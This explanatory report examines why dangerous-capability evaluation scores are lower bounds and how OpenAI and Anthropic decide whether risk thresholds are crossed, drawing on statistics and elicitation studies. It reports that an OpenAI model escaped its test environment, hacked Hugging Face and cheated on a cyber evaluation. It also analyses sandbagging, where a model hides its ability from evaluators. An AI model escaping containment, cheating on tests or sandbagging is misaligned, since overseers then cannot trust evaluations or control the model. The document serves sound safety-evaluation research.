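# Capability Evaluations as Lower Bounds in AI Risk Threshold Decisions

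## What capability evaluations measure and how a threshold is declared crossed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as developing software exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) or helping someone make a pathogen. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a model, and some now also run them during training. Several have published a safety framework, in which the developer names the abilities it is concerned about, sets a level for each, called the capability threshold, and lists the safeguards it will add once a model reaches that level. After testing, the developer makes a determination, which is its formal finding on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

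A score on a capability evaluation is a lower bound, meaning that the model's true capability is at least that high and may be higher by an unknown amount. If a model writes a working exploit during a test, it can write at least that sort of exploit, whatever later tests show. If it fails, the testers know only that their methods and budget did not elicit the ability. A finding of "not crossed" therefore does not show that the model lacks the ability, yet a developer that reaches this finding generally need not add the stronger safeguards.

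### Getting a model to show what it can do

Suppose a woman has forgotten the password to a spreadsheet of family recipes but remembers that it combined a pet's name with a year. Testers want to know whether a particular model could open the file for her.

One tester pastes her story into a chat window. The model can't access the file, so it offers advice and a few guesses, none of which works, and it scores zero. A colleague gives the same model the file, a place to run code, and a scaffold, which is a program that feeds the result of each command back to the model and keeps notes on what it has already tried. The model can now write a short script that combines every likely pet name with every likely year, and this may well open the file.

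The model may also fail at first, for example because its script crashes on a spreadsheet in an old format. It then has to read the error message, find another software library and start again. Halfway through the second attempt, it runs out of tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure how much a model reads and writes. It has used up its inference budget, the amount of computation allowed for the task. If a tester tripled that budget, the same model might open the file.

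Refusals can also lower a model's score. Developers train models to refuse requests that look like break-ins, and this task somewhat resembles one. A model that refuses scores zero, as does a model that can't do the task. To tell these cases apart, testers can use a version of the model with most refusals removed by the developer. They can also train the model further on a few hundred solved examples. Such fine-tuning is one kind of post-training enhancement, a term that covers any gain in ability added after the main training run, including gains from better tools and scaffolds.

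All of this work is elicitation. For a risk assessment, it matters little whether fine-tuning adds an ability or uncovers one if an attacker could do the same thing with similar resources. The important quantity is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test brought out of a model and what other people could bring out of it. If the first tester had reported from the chat window that the model "cannot open locked files", the gap would have been the entire ability.

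### The threat model and the two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is a good example because it covers each step of deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. The process starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it, and where AI would help. OpenAI considers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also have a plausible causal path, be something people could not bring about with the tools of about 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

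Testers must also be able to measure the capability. Capabilities that fail any of these conditions can still go on a secondary list of "Research Categories", which OpenAI promises to study further but for which it sets no thresholds of the same kind. That list includes sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on an evaluation, and the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction.

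OpenAI sets two thresholds for each of the three areas that met all the conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. It reaches the Critical threshold if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
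| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, once connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and builds working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
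| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

These definitions depend heavily on terms like "meaningful" and "significantly," which no automated test can measure directly. OpenAI also cannot give novices a model and observe whether they build a weapon, so it has to test the model on related tasks instead.

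### From a score to a finding

The nearby thing is a proxy. OpenAI calls its automated proxy tests "scalable evaluations" and fixes an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. In the password case, a proxy for skill at password recovery in general might be a set of twenty locked spreadsheets, with twelve opened as the indicative threshold. (Twelve would be somebody's judgment.)

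OpenAI wants these tests to approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could get the model to do. Its testers are therefore supposed to use the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the testers should also fine-tune it, because anyone could retrain it after the release.

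The framework contains no scores. As AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, it does not go into the details of the capability tests at all. OpenAI gives those in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a flagship model released in September 2026, is a recent example. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI starts from the hypothesis that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Four sets of questions stand in for that skill. One asks the model to find and fix real errors in lab protocols that experts wrote. For the other three, the indicative thresholds come from how well human experts do:

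- On 322 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, 36 experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI took 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as its mark. Astra scored 55.78%.
- On 108 open-ended questions about errors in common lab protocols, 19 scientists with PhDs set the mark at 54%, again the 80th percentile. Astra scored 41.36%.
- On 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the mark was 80%, the score that results from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63.33%.

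OpenAI adjusted the last result because Astra had declined to answer, or to answer fully, many of the questions. It counts every such response as correct to get what it calls a conservative upper bound, which raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, or from 38 to 54 of the 60 questions. The mark was 48, so whether Astra was above or below it depended on how the testers scored about 16 full or partial refusals.

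This adjustment is a different remedy from the refusal-free variant that the framework describes. It gives an "upper bound" only in the sense that it limits the error from refusals, on these questions and in this set-up. It does not correct for a scaffold or a budget that was too small, and in the same card OpenAI again calls its results a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more capability. An expert's score is also only a convenient proxy, because the High threshold concerns novices, and a question set cannot establish how much a model with that score would help a novice in a real lab. The proxy could flag a model that answers well but helps little, or clear a model that helps in ways the questions did not cover.

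For that reason the framework has a second, slower kind of evidence, the "deep dive", which is meant to check what the automated tests found. OpenAI lists attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior, consultations with specialists, laboratory studies and assessments by independent testers. Deep dives are expensive, and OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because it is releasing models more often and wants methods that keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to validate them.

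Staff then compile the automated results, along with anything that should affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

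Once a model is found to have crossed the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, plus stronger security during development. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting who gets access. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would suffice. Staff make the case for the safeguards in a second report, and the advisory group judges whether they are enough.

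A finding of "not crossed" requires much less evidence. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra at the Critical level in biology, where none of the four current tests reached the threshold.

That rule is in tension with another passage in the same document. OpenAI writes that because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving, it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse. Yet the inquiry can end when the model fails a set of automated tests. In the password case, an evaluator could acknowledge that a better scaffold might open more of the spreadsheets and still end the inquiry because the model opened only nine.

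OpenAI's framework leaves any correction for the lower bound to the discretion of the people making the finding. The rule uses the word "may", so the group can look further but does not have to. Its determination is supposed to reflect all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, and OpenAI says that it takes the uncertainty into account and reassesses its evaluations as techniques change. A low enough indicative threshold would also help, because it would leave a safety margin between the score that triggers action and the level thought to be dangerous. But the framework does not state how large that margin should be, or what would require the group to order a deep dive.

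If a model did not cross High, versions that OpenAI makes by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tuning it or compressing it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly. A change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can lead OpenAI to test it again. An early mistake would therefore not necessarily last, but somebody has to notice a reason to retest.

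### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI may soon replace the April 2025 text of its Preparedness Framework. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and later stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. Between those announcements, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress.

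As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the result. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new practices, still in development, that would call for a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before a large training run continues. The latest process document is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must now pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release, and the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* is mainly about containing and monitoring models. It does not seem to replace the rules on indicative thresholds, and OpenAI was still making findings of High and Critical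 under version 2 in September. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in California and the European Union and only partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines similar thresholds in different words. Its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. These definitions come from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The policy page was last dated May 26 (Anthropic, 2026), so details may have changed since.

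A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. To reach CB-2, it would have to significantly help stronger actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and the weapons would need the potential to do damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology, but OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline for comparison, while Anthropic's definition has no baseline.

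Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies to systems that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. Under its working definition, a model crosses the threshold once it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The speed criterion in OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is higher, at five times the 2024 pace. A model could therefore plausibly cross one company's threshold and fall well short of the other's without either company having made a measurement error.

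The larger difference is in how test results lead to a finding. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it centers its recommendations on arguments that make a strong case for safety. This avoids a written rule under which one low automated score settles the question, but it also leaves outsiders without a pass mark, fixed in advance, to check the result against.

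## What a failed test can prove

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold rests largely on things the model failed to do. A failure can mislead because the testers made too few attempts or used the wrong methods. Statistical analysis can account well for the number of attempts, but it is little help with methods nobody tried, which are probably the bigger worry.

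### Why a score is a lower bound

Let T be the set of methods that testers used on a model, including their prompts, scaffolds, inference budgets and any fine-tuning. Let A be the set of methods open to a threat actor. The measured score is the best result over T, and the capability that matters for risk is the best result over A. If the threat actor could do everything the testers did, T lies inside A, and the rest of A can raise the maximum but can't lower it:

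best result over T ≤ best result over A

In the password case, the model's capability is at least the better of the two testers' results.

A model's score is a lower bound on its capability only if the scoring is accurate, the answers have not leaked into the training data, and the model doesn't cheat. If the training data included a web page listing the passwords to all twenty test spreadsheets, the model could open every one from memory but be unable to open a twenty-first. Its score would then exceed its capability.

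Small failures of this kind do occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 74.72% to 74.01% after better cheating detection flagged nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a far bigger case. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that the OpenAI models involved obtained information that helped them cheat on the cybersecurity evaluation they were taking. A score obtained that way is not a lower bound on the skills the evaluation was meant to measure. But the break-in itself required hacking skill, so it set a separate lower bound on the models' hacking ability, quite possibly a higher one.

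The inequality can also fail when testers have methods that the threat actor lacks. For example, a developer can test a version of its model that almost never refuses. An attacker with only the public version might not get nearly as far, so the test would overstate the danger from that attacker.

Even when all the conditions hold, the bound applies only to the task in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. The model will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set, and a model may do much better under real conditions than in the test.

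Concluding from a failed test that a model lacks a dangerous capability takes stronger assumptions than concluding from a passed test that it has one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls for developers to state and defend these assumptions in public. The testers must have considered every relevant route to harm, and their elicitation must have been adequate. The proxy task must also be a necessary step toward the dangerous one, so that a model that fails the proxy can't reach the same end by another path. If a model does badly on questions about troubleshooting lab work, for example, its failure is evidence only against threats in which the model would have to do the troubleshooting. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to defend these assumptions for misuse by people, but they see no way to do so at present for a model acting on its own, since it might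 succeed by routes that no human would take.

### Fifty failures in a row

More testing can fix sampling error. Suppose testers settle on one model, one scaffold and one budget, and make 50 independent attempts at writing a working exploit. All of them fail. If the true success rate per attempt is p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

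p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 failures this gives 5.8%. (A common shortcut is the "rule of three", which puts the limit at about 3/n, or 6% here.)

An attacker can try more than once. If the true success rate were at the 5.8% limit, 100 attempts would have a 99.75% chance of producing at least one success. The true rate may well be zero, but fifty failures aren't enough to distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

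For the chance of any success in 100 attempts to be at most 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.05%, and showing that takes about 5,840 straight failures. That many attempts can be practical for short tasks. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives a cost of about $45 for 30 attempts at one software vulnerability. At that price, 5,840 attempts would cost under $9,000 for one task and close to $900,000 for a suite of a hundred. Tasks that take a model hours would cost far more.

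In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5% of software projects with one try per project, and in more than 33% with 30 tries. If each try had a 5% chance of success on every project, 30 tries would have succeeded on about 79% of them. The actual rate was most likely lower because the model had a decent chance on some projects and almost none on others. An average success rate over a mixed set of tasks can therefore be a poor predictor of how often repeated attempts on one target would succeed.

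Attempts are also rarely as independent as the formula requires. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a standard correction, dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 50 attempts were ten variations on each of five prompts, with a correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 26 independent attempts. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and warns against putting the reduced number into the exact formula. An expert who probes a model a hundred times, adjusting after each reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would require another operator to start over without the first operator's notes.

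In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal procedure for what they call negative capability claims. Someone sets an unacceptable success rate, and the testers check whether their results let them reject every rate at or above it. The method works with a few successes as well as none. In a sequential version, testers check the running tally and stop once the evidence is strong enough either way. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

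Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once, since each extra claim of absence is another chance to be wrong. Their simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the claims. With ten capabilities, each claim gets 0.5%, and the limit after 50 failures rises from 5.8% to about 10%. They applied their tools to published results and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

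### Methods that nobody tried

The 5.8% limit applies only to the success rate of the method tested. Fifty failures in a chat window put no limit on the success rate with a scaffold unless the testers assume something about how the two methods relate. More trials in the chat window, even millions, can't supply that assumption.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, calls a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration." The same restriction applies to more sophisticated extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a modest set of test queries to predict how the risk of a rare behavior grows as people send many more, but it does not study changes in the kind of query.

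Hidden conditions cause a similar problem. A model might behave dangerously only in a context that users create but testers rarely do. If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating that context, 10,000 tests have about a 37% chance of missing it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when testers can expect to encounter such a context about once or less, some error is unavoidable for anyone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. This limit remains even if testers choose each question based on earlier answers, but examining the model's internals can overcome it.

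A failed test proves even less if the model is trying to look weak. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) starts from the observation that evaluators can judge only the differences they can perceive. A model that can't tell two inputs apart has to answer both the same way, so an evaluator who can tell them apart will eventually catch it. A model that perceives more finely than its evaluator can ignore the extra detail and answer as a weaker model would. Passing a test therefore proves a minimum level of capability, but no test of behavior can distinguish a weak model from a perfect imitation of one. Pushing the model harder does not help against a perfect imitation, although a more perceptive evaluator may catch an imperfect one.

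Mahran's proof assumes that the model can work out and produce the right imitation, which takes considerable skill. It does not show that any existing model sandbags this well. Still, a safety argument based only on behavior has to assume that the model did not sandbag, and developers could at least write that assumption down.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing over time as estimating a lower bound. They place danger on a single scale, and their estimate is the highest level at which any test detects it. The chance of failing to detect that an AI model has crossed a threshold is e^(−R), where R is the combined sensitivity of the tests aimed between the threshold and the model's true level. If no tests are aimed at that range, R is zero and the testers are certain to miss the crossing.

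In one simulation by Bova and colleagues, the capability scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold sits at 5. With fairly weak tests spread evenly along the scale, testers have a little under a 10% chance of never noticing that models have crossed the threshold, even once models reach the top. If the tests thin out above level 6, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing thins out, it exceeds 80%. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They also assume that tests never raise a false alarm, which means they assume the lower bound rather than derive it. Developers who write plenty of tests for abilities below a threshold and few for abilities above it can still miss the crossing, even if their test suite looks impressive.

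It is sometimes safe to infer that a model lacks a capability without testing it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model, which cannot process audio. We can conclude this from how OpenAI built and trained it. Nobody has a comparable argument that a large general-purpose model could not help with a pathogen.

### How far a failed test should move belief

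A failed test is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have crossed a threshold, so before testing, each model has a 20% chance of having crossed it. The test clears 90% of the 800 safe models, which is 720.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have crossed the danger threshold, and a test clears 720 of the 800 safe ones. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, it also clears 100 of those, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 100 in 820, or about 12%, down from 20% before the test. If it misses only a tenth of them, the chance is 20 in 740, or about 3%. If it misses nine-tenths, it clears dangerous and safe models at the same rate, so its result should not change anyone's estimate.

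| Dangerous models that the test misses | Chance of a crossing after a "clear" result, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in ten | 0.6% | 2.7% | 10% |
| Half | 2.8% | 12% | 36% |
| Nine in ten | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Whether 3% is low enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. But developers rarely know which row of the table applies to them, because the miss rate depends on the elicitation. A weak scaffold, a small budget, or a model that sandbags raises the miss rate.

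Kaur proposes measuring the miss rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. The testers run their whole procedure on it and record how often they fail to detect the capability. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish the resulting rate, and without it outsiders can't tell how strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks the capability. But the new model may recognize the test and hold back where the reference model did not, which would lead the developer to overestimate the test's reliability. There may also be no suitable control if no model has yet crossed the threshold.

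One trial of a good procedure can provide as much evidence as many trials of a mediocre one. In Kaur's example, one red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, the same rates as in the top row of the table. Getting as much evidence from a fixed list of prompts would take about 4,400 prompts if a dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often.

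A second campaign just as good as the first, and fully independent of it, would cut the 2.7% to about 0.3%. Full independence is hard to achieve, though, because two teams that read the same papers and use the same scaffold will tend to miss the same models. If the ability appears only under a method that neither team knows, the second failure adds no evidence. Kaur similarly concludes that a clean result on a fixed set of prompts, however large, barely changes the odds that a model could produce a harmful output under any elicitation at all.

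### Giving the testers an advantage

Ruling out a capability means showing, with stated confidence, that a model lacks it. This requires an upper bound, and one way to get it is to reverse the original inequality. If the testers can do everything the threat actor can do, then A lies inside T, and the best result over T is at least as high as the best result over A. Apart from sampling error, a failed test would then mean that this threat actor would fail too.

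Josh Clymer develops the idea in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The developer replaces each person it can't trust with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in who is at least as dangerous. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors playing lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the likely terrorists, its members are probably more skilled, and they can read the same published research on scaffolds and fine-tuning.

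This argument about labor and skill seems reasonable against amateurs, especially when the testers can also fine-tune the model or use a version without refusals. But the inequality concerns methods, and a hundred contractors could all miss a trick that one obsessive hobbyist finds. A bigger and more varied team makes this less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

Barnett and Thiergart accept the approach in principle but think current evaluations are extremely likely to fall short of it. Outsiders can't easily estimate what a state's specialists could do, since that information is secret. The testers' advantage also disappears if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then fine-tune the model as freely as the testers did.

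A test result can also go out of date. Clymer doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", which will keep improving its methods after the test. He proposes treating a deployment as a series of short periods and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. This works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can add safeguards or withdraw access. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) is otherwise skeptical of relying on restricted access, but describes the elicitation gap as the best argument for it. If a developer can't bound what other people will get out of a model, limiting who can use it is a sensible hedge. Testers can therefore hope to establish a bound only for a certain class of attacker using the methods available at the time, and only for as long as the weights stay secure.

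The model itself may also deliberately underperform on the test. Clymer proposes that developers train it on similar tasks to remove any habit of underperforming, then check this procedure on models that researchers have deliberately taught to hide an ability. If training recovers the hidden ability, the developer has some reason to trust the procedure elsewhere. Clymer discusses the limits of this check at length. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might do it differently from one that researchers taught. People may be unable to demonstrate, or even recognize, the best strategy available to a model that outperforms them. The check can also only show that training recovers an ability that somebody has already seen.

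Clymer did not think the models available when he wrote were capable enough for well-targeted sandbagging. That judgment has to be made again for each new generation of models, and it gets harder to defend as they improve.

### Forecasting the upper end

The other route is for the developer to forecast a range for what people could get out of the model with more effort and later methods, rather than try to match every attacker. If the upper end of that range, the 95th percentile, reaches the threshold, the developer treats the model as though it had crossed. This can't prove that an ability is absent, but it gives a probability that others can check against later events.

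Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate something fairly close to the quantity a developer would need. They used scores from thousands of models to measure how well the best versions do for a given amount of computation in the main training run. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve to the 98th percentile of scores for models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, more models than expected beat the curve in the earliest comparison, and the 98th percentile kept rising over time. The same happened to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions.

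Post-training also adds a lot on those two benchmarks. In the study, models fresh from the main training run were already close to the boundary on knowledge-heavy questions but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. So the forecasts held up best where post-training had little to add, which is discouraging for anyone worried about the elicitation gap. A 98th percentile also leaves out the top 2% of models by design, and an attacker would want to use one of those.

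*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), written by a team partly from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, made a forecast that can now be checked. The team predicted scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, from models' release dates and from how people rated the models' answers. With strong elicitation, they expected the best score to be 66% in January 2026. Their best guess for when a model would reach 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

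Progress was faster. In October 2025, Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 of the challenges, with ten attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved every tested challenge on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 is dated February 2026, two months before the interval begins. The comparison is inexact because the notes describe a subset of 35 challenges. If the other five counted as failures, a perfect score on that subset would be 87.5% overall, just short of the mark.

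One miss doesn't discredit a method designed to be wrong one time in twenty. But the forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction, and for a reason that Pimpale and colleagues had named in advance. Almost all their data came from models that improved mainly through bigger training runs, and developers had just begun training models to make better use of computation while working on a task. A forecast range reflects the methods used to improve the models in its data, so a new kind of method can produce models that exceed it. Their forecast also concerns the best model at a given date, whereas a determination needs a range for one particular model under continued effort.

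Both routes leave some uncertainty that a safety margin must cover. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls for a large margin whenever a developer argues that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm, since later scaffolds might make the model dangerous. GPT-2 was weak enough to leave a large margin. The paper rates this kind of argument as weak for more advanced systems, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably already have some of the dangerous capabilities.

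## Experiments that test the same model with more effort

The size of the safety margin needed depends on how much more capability other people could get from a model than its testers did. Researchers can measure part of that difference by retesting one model on the same tasks with better tools, more computation or more attempts. The model must stay the same, but published comparisons often change it. For example, *Frontier Lag* illustrates how much reasoning modes, scaffolds and tools each add to a coding score, but four of its factors also involve a change of model.

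### METR's study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base model (the model produced by the main training run), so a better score might have come from that difference rather than from post-training.

The first part of the experiment measured how much OpenAI's own work had improved GPT-4. METR put successive versions of the model into the same simple scaffold, which could only run shell commands and Python code. The base model completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% (±6 points). METR got about as large a gain by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

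METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in stages, adding tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. In the most elaborate scaffold, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. With all these changes, the score rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. If the two error margins are independent, the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points.

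Scaffolds can also reduce performance. Two publicly available ones, AutoGPT and an agent built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold using the same model.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise an agent's ability dramatically once a developer has fine-tuned the model competently, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. The study doesn't establish how far this applies to dangerous capabilities, because question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight in its 195 tasks, and cybersecurity only 2%. The gain from 5% to 30% may overstate what post-training adds, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and picked tasks at a difficulty that suited its agents, which probably exaggerated the differences between them. The 8-point gain may understate what a determined team could add afterwards,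 because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and never trained its agents on human demonstrations.

### A procedure for deciding which failures count

Alongside the study, METR published a procedure for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without the testers having to do all of that work themselves. The testers start with basic fine-tuning, suitable tools and the best scaffold they have. They then work on a development set, a group of practice tasks that won't count toward the final score, and sort the model's failures by how easily someone could fix them:

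- A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Refusals and bugs in the scaffold belong here, as does an agent that submits an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unspent.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, for example when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand that might do damage elsewhere. An agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens would do better here if it hurried, and worse on tasks that need care.

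The testers fix or patch over every spurious failure. They also make a good-faith effort to fix the real failures, and may stop once they have dealt with the five most important causes and only new kinds of failure are appearing. They then score the model on a separate test set. If a spurious failure turns up there, they can fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Real failures on the test set still count as failures.

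Keeping the two sets apart guards against a scaffold that works only on the practice tasks. METR treats a much higher score on the practice set than on the test set as a warning sign. A low success rate on easy tasks is another, because it suggests something is wrong with the elicitation. An outside reviewer can read the records of the test runs and check that each failure was put in the right category. At the end, the testers have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and METR would ideally have another team try to prove them wrong.

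A score based only on what the model did is a lower bound, but counting fixable failures as successes makes it partly a forecast of what the model would do after fixes that nobody has made. The forecast is probably more useful for a risk assessment, but only if testers can tell easy fixes from hard ones. METR called its recommendations informed guesses. When it published the procedure, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three categories behave as described.

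### Larger inference budgets

In the 2024 study, METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and its agents' scores had leveled off by then. On hacking tasks, this was no longer true of models released around November 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests that AISI and the security firm Irregular ran in parallel. Each gave its own private hacking tasks to older and newer models. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. To let the models work for that long, AISI's scaffold condensed the earlier history whenever it was about to exceed what a model can read at once.

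About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI can't say exactly how much of this came from the scaffold and how much from the models, and its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

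The extra computation was cheap. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would come to about $3,550, which a developer and many attackers could easily afford. AISI also describes Irregular's measure of cost per success, which falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as more of the money goes to attempts that won't succeed. A tester with limited money could sensibly stop where the cost per success is lowest, but an attacker who needs only one success might have good reason to spend more.

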